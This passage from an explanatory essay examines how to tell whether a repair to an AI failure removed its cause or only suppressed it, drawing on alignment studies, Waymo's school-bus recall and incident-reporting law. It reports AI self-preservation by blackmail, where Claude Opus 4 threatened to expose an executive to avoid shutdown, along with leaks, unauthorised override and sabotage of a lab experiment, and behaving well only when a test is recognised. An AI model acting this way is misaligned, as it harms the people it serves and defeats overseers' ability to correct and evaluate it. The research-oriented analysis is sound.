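| Held-out cases far from the repair data | The failure is rare | It is nearly as common as before | The model recognises the test |
| Related failures | They decline too | They stay | A related failure may have its own cause |
| Matched control repair | The control does much less | If the repair only added general caution, the control does about as well | A narrow suppression also beats the control |
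| Larger dose of the repair | Distant cases keep improving | Only cases like the repair data improve | The model may start refusing everything |
| Putting the cause back | The failure returns | Little changes | Enough bad data teaches any model to fail |
| Further training on other data | The failure stays rare | It tends to return | The new data may itself discourage the failure |
| Relearning from bad data | As slow as in a model that never failed | Much faster | Some failures are easy for any model to learn |

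At the shop, a customer who threatens to leave a bad review is a fairly distant case for the assistant trained on the 500 refusals, because none of them mentions reviews. Free delivery is a poor choice of related failure, because the assistant learned to offer it from different transcripts than those that led to the refunds. The retrained assistant could keep offering free delivery even after its engineers had removed the cause of the refunds.

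A control for the 500 refusals could be 500 examples of handling ordinary complaints. If those lower the rate nearly as much, the refusals probably worked by making the assistant more careful in general. Putting the transcripts back in the training data should return the retrained assistant's rate to about 30%. The other assistant's training data still includes them, so its improvement depends entirely on the refusals.

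All seven tests assume that the model still works. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to follow hints that pointed to wrong answers, then tried several ways to stop the model from following them. Gradient ascent, which trains the model away from its bad answers, cut the rate at which hints misled the model from 71.9% to 0.6%. But the model then answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly, so the method had broken it.

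### Further training and relearning

He and colleagues tested whether repairs persisted for failures with a narrow trigger, such as a claim that a senior researcher had given the answer, and for emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code. After each repair, they trained the model further, either on the data that had created the failure or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples.

On GPT-OSS-20B, a hint could flip 70.3% of answers before supervised fine-tuning and 5.9% after it. But the researchers found that this training often left the behaviour only shallowly suppressed and easy to reactivate. They draw on earlier work by Qi and colleagues, in which safety training mostly changed the first few words of an answer, so a model that gets past those words can carry on in the old way. Their own method, PEARL, starts some reinforcement learning attempts partway through a bad answer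 so that the model practises recovering. It cut the rate to 2.0%, and in most settings the failure returned least after PEARL.

The exception was Qwen3-4B with the narrow trigger, where plain fine-tuning held up better under heavy retraining on the bad data. The trigger was known, so the repair examples could address it directly. A repair aimed at the symptom can therefore last when the whole failure depends on one recognisable cue.

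Relearning tests measure how quickly the failure returns under training meant to restore it. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) checked such tests on small models for which the correct result was known. Kaleem taught GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base the birth cities of invented people. A comparison model never learned 48 of these cities. Other models learned all the cities and were then trained to stop giving those 48, with their lower layers frozen so that the information had to remain there.

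Ordinary and reworded questions barely distinguished the suppressed models from the one that had never known the answers, scoring 0.51 to 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kaleem then retrained each model on half of the forgotten people and measured how much it improved on the other half, using people no model had known as a control. This test scored 0.65 to 0.80.

Testing on the other half matters because training on an answer teaches it even to a model that never knew it. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) handles this by retraining on related paragraphs that leave the answers out. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) instead trained on the deleted secret itself, which returned within one to three steps, compared with two for the unedited model. Those counts are hard to interpret without knowing how fast a model that never had the secret would learn it.

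Slow relearning can mislead too. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) removed rules from the artificial grammar that networks were trained on. Early in fine-tuning, the networks could relearn most of the suppressed rules much faster than untrained networks learned them, but after long fine-tuning this advantage disappeared. The lowest-level rule took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because training first had to undo the suppression. Relearning faster than a proper control is therefore good evidence of suppression, but slow relearning is weaker evidence of removal.

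### The blackmail evaluation

Anthropic's work on blackmail is the most complete published attempt to trace a symptom to its cause in a deployed model. In the original 2025 study, a model managed email for a fictional company and learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs when it faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, and in 86% when it faced only replacement. None of the 16 models tested resorted to blackmail when there was neither a threat nor a conflict, so the threat and the conflict were triggers.

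Anthropic calls this behaviour agentic misalignment, meaning that a model acting on its own deliberately chooses harmful means. The researchers had repeatedly rewritten the scenarios to make Claude models misbehave and had closed off the honest alternatives, so the 96% blackmail rate is not an estimate of how often this would happen in real use. A system prompt that forbade using personal affairs as leverage cut blackmail to 37%. The same instructions forbade disclosing confidential information, but leaks to a competitor fell only from 96% to 75%.

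A year later, in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues considered three hypotheses about where the disposition came from: an accidental reward for blackmail, spillover from other training, such as capabilities training, and a gap in safety training. They favour the gap, which would leave the model to fall back, in unfamiliar situations, on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave.

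When the researchers ran a scaled-down version of the safety training, which was nearly all chat without tools, on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly and soon levelled off. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the story wasn't called Claude. The researchers suggest this is because another name detaches the model from the character that safety training had shaped. The rate was still quite high when the AI was called Claude.

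They also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, without changing the later training. None of the stories was about blackmail, but misbehaviour fell significantly. In another experiment, they added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to the chats used in reinforcement learning. The user's requests stayed the same and never needed the tools, yet the model improved somewhat faster on the misbehaviour tests.

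### Which training examples worked

The obvious repair was to train on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which the model could advance its goal by acting unethically, and trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which it declined to. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average result after this training on three tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

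| Added training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, model declines (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, model declines and reasons about its values | about 3% |
| The same, scaled up to 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice, without the step that improves the prompts | 2% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite of the answers | 19% |

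For the third row, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its answers, such as to be open about uncertainty and to work within established rules. They deleted those instructions before training. The model declined in both versions, so the fall from 15% to 3% came from how it explained itself. The amount of data is an unlikely explanation, because a subset of the comparisons gave similar results when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts.

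In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only advises. For example, a power-grid engineer asks whether to let automated defences act without human approval. Claude drafted each scenario and answer, then rewrote the answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. The table's figure of about 1% comes from the researchers' statement that the final rewrite accounts for a 19-fold reduction.

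The 19% result serves as a matched control. Advice on the same kinds of dilemmas, but with less polished answers, had almost no effect, so adding more conversations about ethics is not enough. The experiment doesn't show that the reasoning made the difference, though, because a rewrite can also change the tone, the length and the advice itself.

The best evidence that the advice data did more than suppress the symptom comes from cases unlike the target tests. On a broad automated assessment of conduct, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, while training on scenarios similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour there. Increasing the similar scenarios from 30 to 85 million tokens improved results on the three target tests, but that improvement was likely whether the training had fixed the cause or only suppressed the symptom.

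In another set of models, training on documents about the constitution and on stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. With the documents, the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, as expected if more data keeps reducing blackmail in cases the data doesn't mention.

To test whether better behaviour would persist through further training, Kutasov and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller model, three of which had trained on constitution documents. The versions that behaved better at the start still behaved better afterwards. This was an easy test, because the researchers used only environments that target harmlessness, which they had picked as the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. Training on difficult coding tasks with exploitable tests would be a harder one, and they do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning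 to cheat there.

### Why a near-zero score did not settle it

Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios similar to the agentic misalignment tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions twice in about 52,000 prompts from those tests. That many prompts give a precise estimate of the rate of deception, but only for variations on a few scenarios close to the training data. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that data. Direct training had mostly fixed the model's behavior on the tests, which is also what we would expect if it had only suppressed a symptom.

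Opus 4.5 and later models didn't train on these scenarios, so a perfect score from them is stronger evidence, though still imperfect because their pretraining data may include Anthropic's published account of the scenarios.

A better test is to look for related failures in new situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed models in a fictional laboratory that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. None of the five Claude models compared, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, secretly sabotaged the work, but in 39 of their 100 runs they blocked or changed it without authorisation and told the team. The rate ranged from 2 runs in 20 for Opus 4.7 to 13 in 20 for Opus 4.6.

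Open interference is much less serious than blackmail, and the researchers had searched for a scenario that would provoke it, partly by testing Opus 4.5. The result still shows that a tendency to override people in charge remained after the blackmail stopped. In a later system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, and the blackmail scores had not predicted those incidents.

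### Whether the study found the origin

A fix can work without showing what caused the problem. Well-reasoned advice would probably have reduced blackmail under all three hypotheses, so the result is only weak evidence for any one of them over the others.

The effect of the AI's name is more informative. If a faulty reward had taught Claude to blackmail, the behaviour should have been at least as common under the name Claude as under other names, but it was less common. However, training affects the same weights whatever the name, and changing the name might also make a story seem more or less artificial.

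Kutasov and colleagues also argue against both rival hypotheses on the grounds that misbehaviour declined during reinforcement learning even in the baseline model. This is reasonable evidence against the idea that safety training rewarded blackmail, but weak evidence against spillover from capability training, because the run used only harmlessness environments. A direct test of spillover would repeat the original training with and without the suspected capability environments.

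The advice data nearly eliminated the problem even though it consisted of plain chats, which suggests that the cause wasn't a lack of examples with tools. Adding tool definitions came closer to filling that supposed gap but produced only a small improvement. The model seems to have lacked training that carried over to new situations, but almost any successful addition of data would fit that description.

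The diagnosis had become more specific by the time it reached the public. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reported that Anthropic now thought the blackmail came primarily from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The technical post says the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction. The experiments it describes added positive stories about AI but did not remove the negative ones.

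Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did try removal in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI, and asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in several thousand scenarios. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any post-training.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
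|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI lowered the rate of bad choices by 14 to 18 points, so that text is one cause of bad choices in these models. Most of the bad choices remained, so it is far from the only cause. Each question had only two options, so random guessing would give 50%, and some of the "misaligned" answers may just be mistakes by a weak model.

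Adding good documents and leaving the bad text in place worked far better than removing the bad text, which was the suspected cause, so judging the bad text's importance by the success of that remedy would greatly exaggerate it. After post-training, with a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AIs also did better than the ordinary one, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that such documents make assistants misbehave.

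*Teaching Claude Why* shows that its remedies work, some of them well beyond the original test. Its evidence makes a gap in safety training a more likely cause of the blackmail than an accidental reward for it. It doesn't show how much of the behaviour came from science fiction, from the rest of pretraining or from training for capabilities. Anthropic didn't need to know that to improve its models, but a developer who responded by deleting stories about evil robots would be relying on the least tested part of the explanation.

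### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make a suppressed failure look like a cured one, because a model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested will pass regardless of how it behaves elsewhere. The strong test described earlier had pass probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1. If the model recognises the test 80% of the time and then always behaves well, these become 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94 and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. A pass would then raise a 50% probability that the repair reached the cause to only 53%, which is no better than the weak test.

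Training on artificial dilemmas may also teach a model to spot them. Anthropic suspects that its expanded safety training had this effect on Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of the model remarked on being evaluated in 16.6% of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found unambiguous references to being evaluated in 58% of its tests, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. On 100 synthetic dilemmas like those used in training, Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved.

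A correlation between suspecting a test and behaving well doesn't show that one causes the other. In the original blackmail study, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was being tested. The model blackmailed someone in 55.1% of the runs where it thought the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it thought it was a test. It could have persuaded itself that the situation was a test for the same reasons that it declined to blackmail anyone.

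Comparing these runs with those that lacked the instruction is more informative. With the instruction, the model resorted to blackmail in at most 30% of runs, even if every undecided run ended that way, compared with at least 86% without it. The instruction changed what the model did, either by making it consider whether it was in a test or perhaps just by making it stop and think.

Anthropic intervened directly on Sonnet 4.5's suspicion by suppressing, one at a time, 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent ideas such as fiction or testing. The model voiced less suspicion each time, and suppressing some of the directions also raised misbehaviour on the 100 dilemmas from zero to as much as 8–9%. Suppressing ten random directions produced no misbehaviour, so general disruption probably doesn't explain the increase.

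The 8–9% is the worst of 14 results, and with 100 prompts each it can't be distinguished from Sonnet 4's 11%. On these dilemmas, much of the apparent improvement might come from the model recognising the test. On research sabotage, that recognition explains little, because misbehaviour rose to only a few percent, against over 40% for Sonnet 4. In a test about financial crimes, the model seldom voiced suspicion, and suppressing the directions didn't change its behaviour. Zvi adds in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model also improved in tests that looked just like ordinary use. The repair was evidently partly real, but the near-zero score overstated it.

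Anthropic was more cautious about its next model, Haiku 4.5. It withheld full results from these tests because it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real situations (system card, quoted in Willison, 2025). Seven months later, a shorter version of Kutasov and colleagues' post listed Haiku 4.5 as the first Claude model with a perfect score on the agentic misalignment evaluation. Given Anthropic's doubts about the tests, that score deserves little weight.

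More recent findings are mixed on how much a model's awareness of being tested matters. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 says it is being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, but that this has so far had modest effects on its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. The paper also notes that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

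Awareness of being tested doesn't always improve conduct, either. In the laboratory scenario of Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test in 12 of 20 runs, more than any other model, and also committed nearly all the secret sabotage. It committed sabotage in 7 of the 12 runs where it suspected a test and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to be meaningful.

The simplest precaution is to drop the runs in which the model says it suspects a test and check whether the result holds. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) does this when comparing two ways of giving a model information, and the difference between them remains. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that a simple measurement of activations could distinguish test prompts from real conversations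 in all six open models they studied. At least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would. They instructed their judge model to choose the lower category when in doubt, while the scale in *Value Leakage* (2026) also counts remarks about a "sandbox" or a "controlled setting", so rates from different studies aren't directly comparable.

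### The case for requiring mechanistic evidence

These results strengthen the objection that testing from outside can never prove a disposition is gone, and that only an account of the internal computation could. Kaleem's frozen models, for example, answered almost exactly like a model that had never learned the facts, although the facts were still inside them. A probe trained on their activations detected the difference, scoring 0.81 to 0.91.

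But the same kind of probe failed on real methods for making a model forget. In models treated with two of these methods, it detected no more trace of the facts than in a model that had never learned them, yet the treated models relearned the facts much faster than that model could learn them. An auditor who relied only on the internal evidence would have wrongly certified that the facts had been removed.

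Kaleem also found a warning sign in the output probabilities. A model that never learned where someone was born should not give the right city an especially low probability, but every model trained to forget did. In GPT-2, the log-probability of the right answer averaged −9 for the model that never learned it and −28 to −46 for the models trained to forget it. Part of the drop came from general damage, since most of the methods also lowered the probabilities for people the models had never learned about. The models were tiny and the facts were one word long, and nobody has shown that the sign works for a disposition such as giving in to threats.

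The objection is right that good behaviour on familiar tests proves little, but internal evidence isn't conclusive either, because measurements of activations also have to be checked against models whose condition is known. Outside evidence can also come from interventions such as retraining, relearning and changing the pretraining data, which can expose differences that ordinary questions miss.

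In the blackmail case, behavioural tests on very different scenarios showed that training on scenarios like the blackmail one had not solved the broader problem. The pretraining experiments of Tice and colleagues showed that text about AI explains some of the bad behaviour, but not all of it. The internal experiments on Sonnet 4.5 estimated how much the model's good behaviour depended on recognising that it was being tested, which neither of the other methods could have done. None of this required a full account of how the model decides to blackmail someone, and Anthropic judged the internal experiments by counting how often the model misbehaved.

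How much internal evidence a developer should require depends on how well the model can detect tests and how much harm a failure could do. The furniture shop can test its assistant with real customers' messages, which the assistant cannot identify as a test, and an occasional improper refund does little harm. If a model often detects tests and a single failure could do serious harm, its developer has good reason to measure what the model represents internally before accepting a test result with no failures.

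## Following the repair in use and reporting what was found

A team can test a repair on a few thousand cases before release, but users then run the system millions of times, often in conditions nobody tested. Some failures are so rare that they appear only at that scale. Before release, the team should decide what it will count while the system is in use, and what count would make it reopen the investigation.

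### Counting failures after release

In a staged rollout, the developer gives the repaired version to a small share of users and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. If the developer picks these users at random, the rest serve as a control group over the same days. A staged rollout works well for catching common new faults but is nearly useless for confirming the repair of a rare one. If the old version failed 10 times in a million uses, a first stage of 10,000 uses would contain 0.1 failures on average even if the repair did nothing.

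The recurrence rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. For the furniture shop's assistant, an opportunity is a chat in which a customer threatens legal action. If such threats fall from 5% of chats to 1% because a faulty sofa model has sold out, improper refunds per chat will fall by about 80% even if the repair had no effect.

Suppose a system failed 10 times in a million uses before its repair and has not failed since. If the repair had only halved the failure rate, to 5 per million, the chance of no failures in *n* million uses would be e^(−5*n*). This falls to 5% at *n* = 0.6, so the team needs about 600,000 uses without a failure before it can believe, at the 5% significance level, that the rate has at least halved.

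That calculation treats the old rate as known, but ten failures give only a rough estimate of it. If the new rate were half the old one, each failure would have a probability of 1/(1 + *n*/2) of falling in the old period. All ten did, and

(1/(1 + *n*/2))¹⁰ = 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 0.70.

The team therefore needs about 700,000 uses without a failure. A repair that only just halved the rate would almost never pass, because it would average 3.5 failures over that many uses. A repair has to cut the rate by about 90% to have an even chance of passing.

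A smaller improvement takes more uses to detect. In two million uses, the old rate would produce 20 failures on average and half that rate would produce 10. A count of 12 or fewer would occur 79% of the time if the rate had halved and 4% of the time if it hadn't changed.

The same arithmetic gives the threshold for reopening the case. If the team expects a successful repair to leave at most 2 failures per million uses, it could reopen the case at the fifth failure within the first million. A repair that works as expected would reach that threshold about 5% of the time, and a useless one 97% of the time. Some failures should reopen the case on their own, such as one that could not have happened if the diagnosis were complete.

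### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs cars that rely on trained models to recognise their surroundings and predict what other road users will do. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children on an ordinary two-lane road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October after a case in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes that case.

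Waymo gave its diagnosis in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles such as school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the road. Waymo's engineers found this in October while analysing a rise in such events. The company updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November so that clearing the road no longer took priority over staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or stop arm out.

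The update changed the car's priorities, and Waymo doesn't report restoring the old prediction method. The update also included other improvements to how the car behaves around school buses, so even a clear fall in violations wouldn't have shown which change worked. The recall of 3,067 vehicles, filed on 10 December, made no further changes to the cars because they all already had the update. When it announced the recall, Waymo said it believed the fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

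The violations continued. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Austin's school district, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses, complained on 20 November of five violations since Waymo's 5 November letter about the update. Those five are weak evidence against the repair, because some cars didn't receive it until 17 November. The later violations are better evidence. The district had counted 19 violations when it complained and 24 by mid-January, an increase of five. By a rough count of school weeks, the autumn pace would have produced about seven more in that time. Even with no improvement, five or fewer would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

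One January case had a cause that the November update could not have removed. On the 12th, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The update may have fixed the behaviour Waymo had diagnosed, but the same symptom returned with a different cause.

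There were earlier signs that the diagnosis didn't cover everything. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the behaviour, although Austin alone had documented 19 violations. Some violations may not have led to a citation, but the recall report doesn't classify the rest. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onwards. Any that happened before the August release must have had a different cause. The Verge reported that Waymo's safety chief later said the company was evaluating each incident and collecting data on different lighting patterns. This suggests that engineers were also considering whether the cars failed to recognise the buses' signals.

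Another violation followed on 25 March 2026, and the NTSB added it to its investigation (Talk 1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). In November, NHTSA opened a formal query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had been adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

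This finding shows that the update didn't eliminate the violations, but their weekly rate may still have fallen, because the periods before and after the update are very unequal. Waymo's cars had used the faulty release widely for about nine school weeks before the update was complete. If NHTSA counted incidents until it opened the query, the period afterwards was about 35 school weeks. If just over half of the violations came in that later period, their weekly rate was about a quarter of the earlier one.

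Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). There were about 20 school weeks between March and November, excluding the summer holidays, which would exaggerate the evidence if counted. Zero citations in 20 weeks gives a 95% upper bound on the citation rate of 3/20, or 0.15 a week. Austin's cameras had recorded about one violation a week in the winter. If the statement is accurate and the police still issue citations as before, the improvement is real, though the public can't tell which change produced it.

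A proper recurrence rate would divide violations by encounters with stopped school buses. Waymo has cited "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" nationwide, but that may include moving buses. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required that denominator, the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. The incident totals in Waymo's November filing are confidential.

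Neither agency has yet published a conclusion on what caused the later violations. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report 12 to 24 months after its investigation began in January. In late November, Waymo issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars, one of them because cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Nothing published links this failure to the school bus violations, but both involve cars failing to remain stopped, so an investigator would want to check for a common cause.

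### Whether there is a root cause to find

Waymo's diagnosis left some violations unexplained, which would not surprise safety researchers. Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in medicine, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that naming a root cause after an accident is fundamentally mistaken. Complex systems have many defences, so an accident happens only when several faults combine, each of which would be harmless alone. Cook argued that investigators single out one fault because people want something definite to blame.

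Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects to explaining accidents as chains of events. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats accidents as failures of control and asks why the people, software and rules meant to keep a system safe did not do so. A chain of events can always be traced further back, so the investigator chooses where to stop, and that choice often reflects what the investigator already knows how to fix.

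The "five whys", a method from Toyota, is the usual target of such criticism. In its standard example, a machine stops because a fuse blew, the fuse blew because a bearing was dry, the bearing was dry because a pump was failing, the pump was failing because its shaft was worn, and the shaft wore out because no strainer kept metal scraps out of the oil. Alan Card, in *The problem with '5 whys'* (2017), objected that the method restricts investigators to a single causal path and that stopping after five questions is arbitrary. Someone who asked why nobody had noticed the failing pump would have reached a different root cause and a different repair.

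Engineers can reply that they have to change something, and that a list of forty contributing factors doesn't help them choose what. They also don't need a unique cause, because on the interventionist definition several factors can each be a cause, and they can measure how much changing each one lowers the failure rate. Sometimes a single change accounts for nearly all of a failure, as with the error that deleted Claude Code's reasoning.

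Cook and Leveson are right to reject the idea of a single root cause. In the Waymo case, a single chain from the violations to the August release leaves out the remote assistant. Early causes are still just as worth finding, but we should expect more than one and treat a diagnosis as covering only the failures it explains.

### When to stop asking why

The engineer should keep asking "why" while *p* × *B* > *C*, where *p* is the probability that the next answer would lead to a better repair, *B* is the harm that the better repair would prevent, and *C* is the effort needed to find the answer.

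At the furniture shop, the team spends an afternoon finding out why the 4,000 transcripts were in the training data and learns that nobody checks such data against the refund policy. The question was worth asking because adding a check prevents other failures too. The team could also ask why the person who chose the data was in a hurry, and might get a true answer, but if they would add the same check anyway, *p* is close to zero and they can stop.

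This rule limits how far back to trace one path, but an investigation can also stop too soon by missing other paths. The engineer can match each recorded failure to the cause that explains it and see which failures are left over. If a diagnosis explains 12 of 19 failures, the engineer still needs to explain the other seven before declaring the problem solved, however far back the first chain goes. It also helps to ask what else could produce the symptom if the diagnosed cause were gone. For Waymo, one other possible cause is the remote assistants. NHTSA asked about their role on 3 December, almost six weeks before one of them gave the wrong answer.

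A team can stop investigating when a deeper explanation would not change the repair and the remaining unexplained failures are too few or too minor to justify more work. Either judgment can be wrong, so the team should keep applying its threshold for reopening the case.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act deals with causes most directly in Article 73, which covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights. After reporting one, the provider must carry out "the necessary investigations", including a risk assessment and corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that "may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes of the incident". Keeping the failing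 version is also good engineering practice, because a team that overwrites it loses its baseline.

For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures". The article doesn't mention causes, but companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice accompanying the Act promise to "investigate the causes and effects of serious incidents". Their reports must include "a root cause analysis with a description of the model's outputs" that led to the incident, and the factors that contributed to those outputs, such as the inputs and any safeguards that failed. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and the final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

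California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires much less. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement describing the critical safety incident", but it doesn't have to state a cause.

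None of these rules requires a control experiment or a published diagnosis. Most failures described in AI companies' post-mortems, such as flattery or a tendency to mention goblins, would probably not count as incidents under them. A legal duty to name a cause also doesn't ensure a careful answer. On Waymo's recall form, the field for the cause is blank, and the diagnosis appears under the description of the defect instead.

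### A report that an outsider can check

An outsider can check a diagnosis only if the report gives the evidence for each step, including the evidence that didn't fit. The table shows what the furniture shop might publish, with hypothetical results.

| Part of the report | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Failure and denominator | Promises a refund outside the policy, per chat with a legal threat |
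| Hypotheses considered | Old transcripts, a reward for satisfied customers, a new system prompt |
| Intervention | Retraining without the 4,000 transcripts: 30% to 2% |
| Control | Retraining without 4,000 random examples: 30% |
| Null result | Restoring the old system prompt: 29% in 1,000 chats |
| Not tested | Retraining without the satisfaction reward |
| Confidence in each link | Transcripts taught the habit: 95%. Selection by satisfaction score let them in: 99%. No other data teaches it: 60% |
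| Reopen the case if | 30 or more improper promises occur in 1,000 chats with a threat |

Each of the three judgments has its own confidence figure because a single grade for the whole explanation would not show which judgment is least certain. If the judgments are independent, the probability that all three are right is only about 56%. The first two are enough to justify removing the transcripts, and a reader can use the third to see where the failure is most likely to come back from.

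Null results show which explanations the team has ruled out, and how precisely. They also show how many things the team tried, which matters because if it made forty attempts, a few would probably seem to work by chance.

Waymo's recall report describes the proposed mechanism and the dates better than many company post-mortems do. It mentions "successful validation" of the update but gives no test results, no violation rate before or after, and no rival hypotheses. Waymo could check the first link in that mechanism by replaying the same recorded bus encounters with the old and new prediction methods and publishing how often the car moved off with each. It could check the repair by reporting violations per thousand encounters with stopped buses for each software version and listing the violations it still can't explain.

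Some evidence has to stay private, such as customers' messages or details that would help an attacker. A company can still publish totals and show the rest to a regulator or independent auditor. NHTSA's request to Waymo is a useful template for that fuller disclosure. For every incident, NHTSA asked for the exact software version, the causes and contributing factors, and any part played by remote assistance. It also asked for every related test and design change, with dates, findings and reasons.
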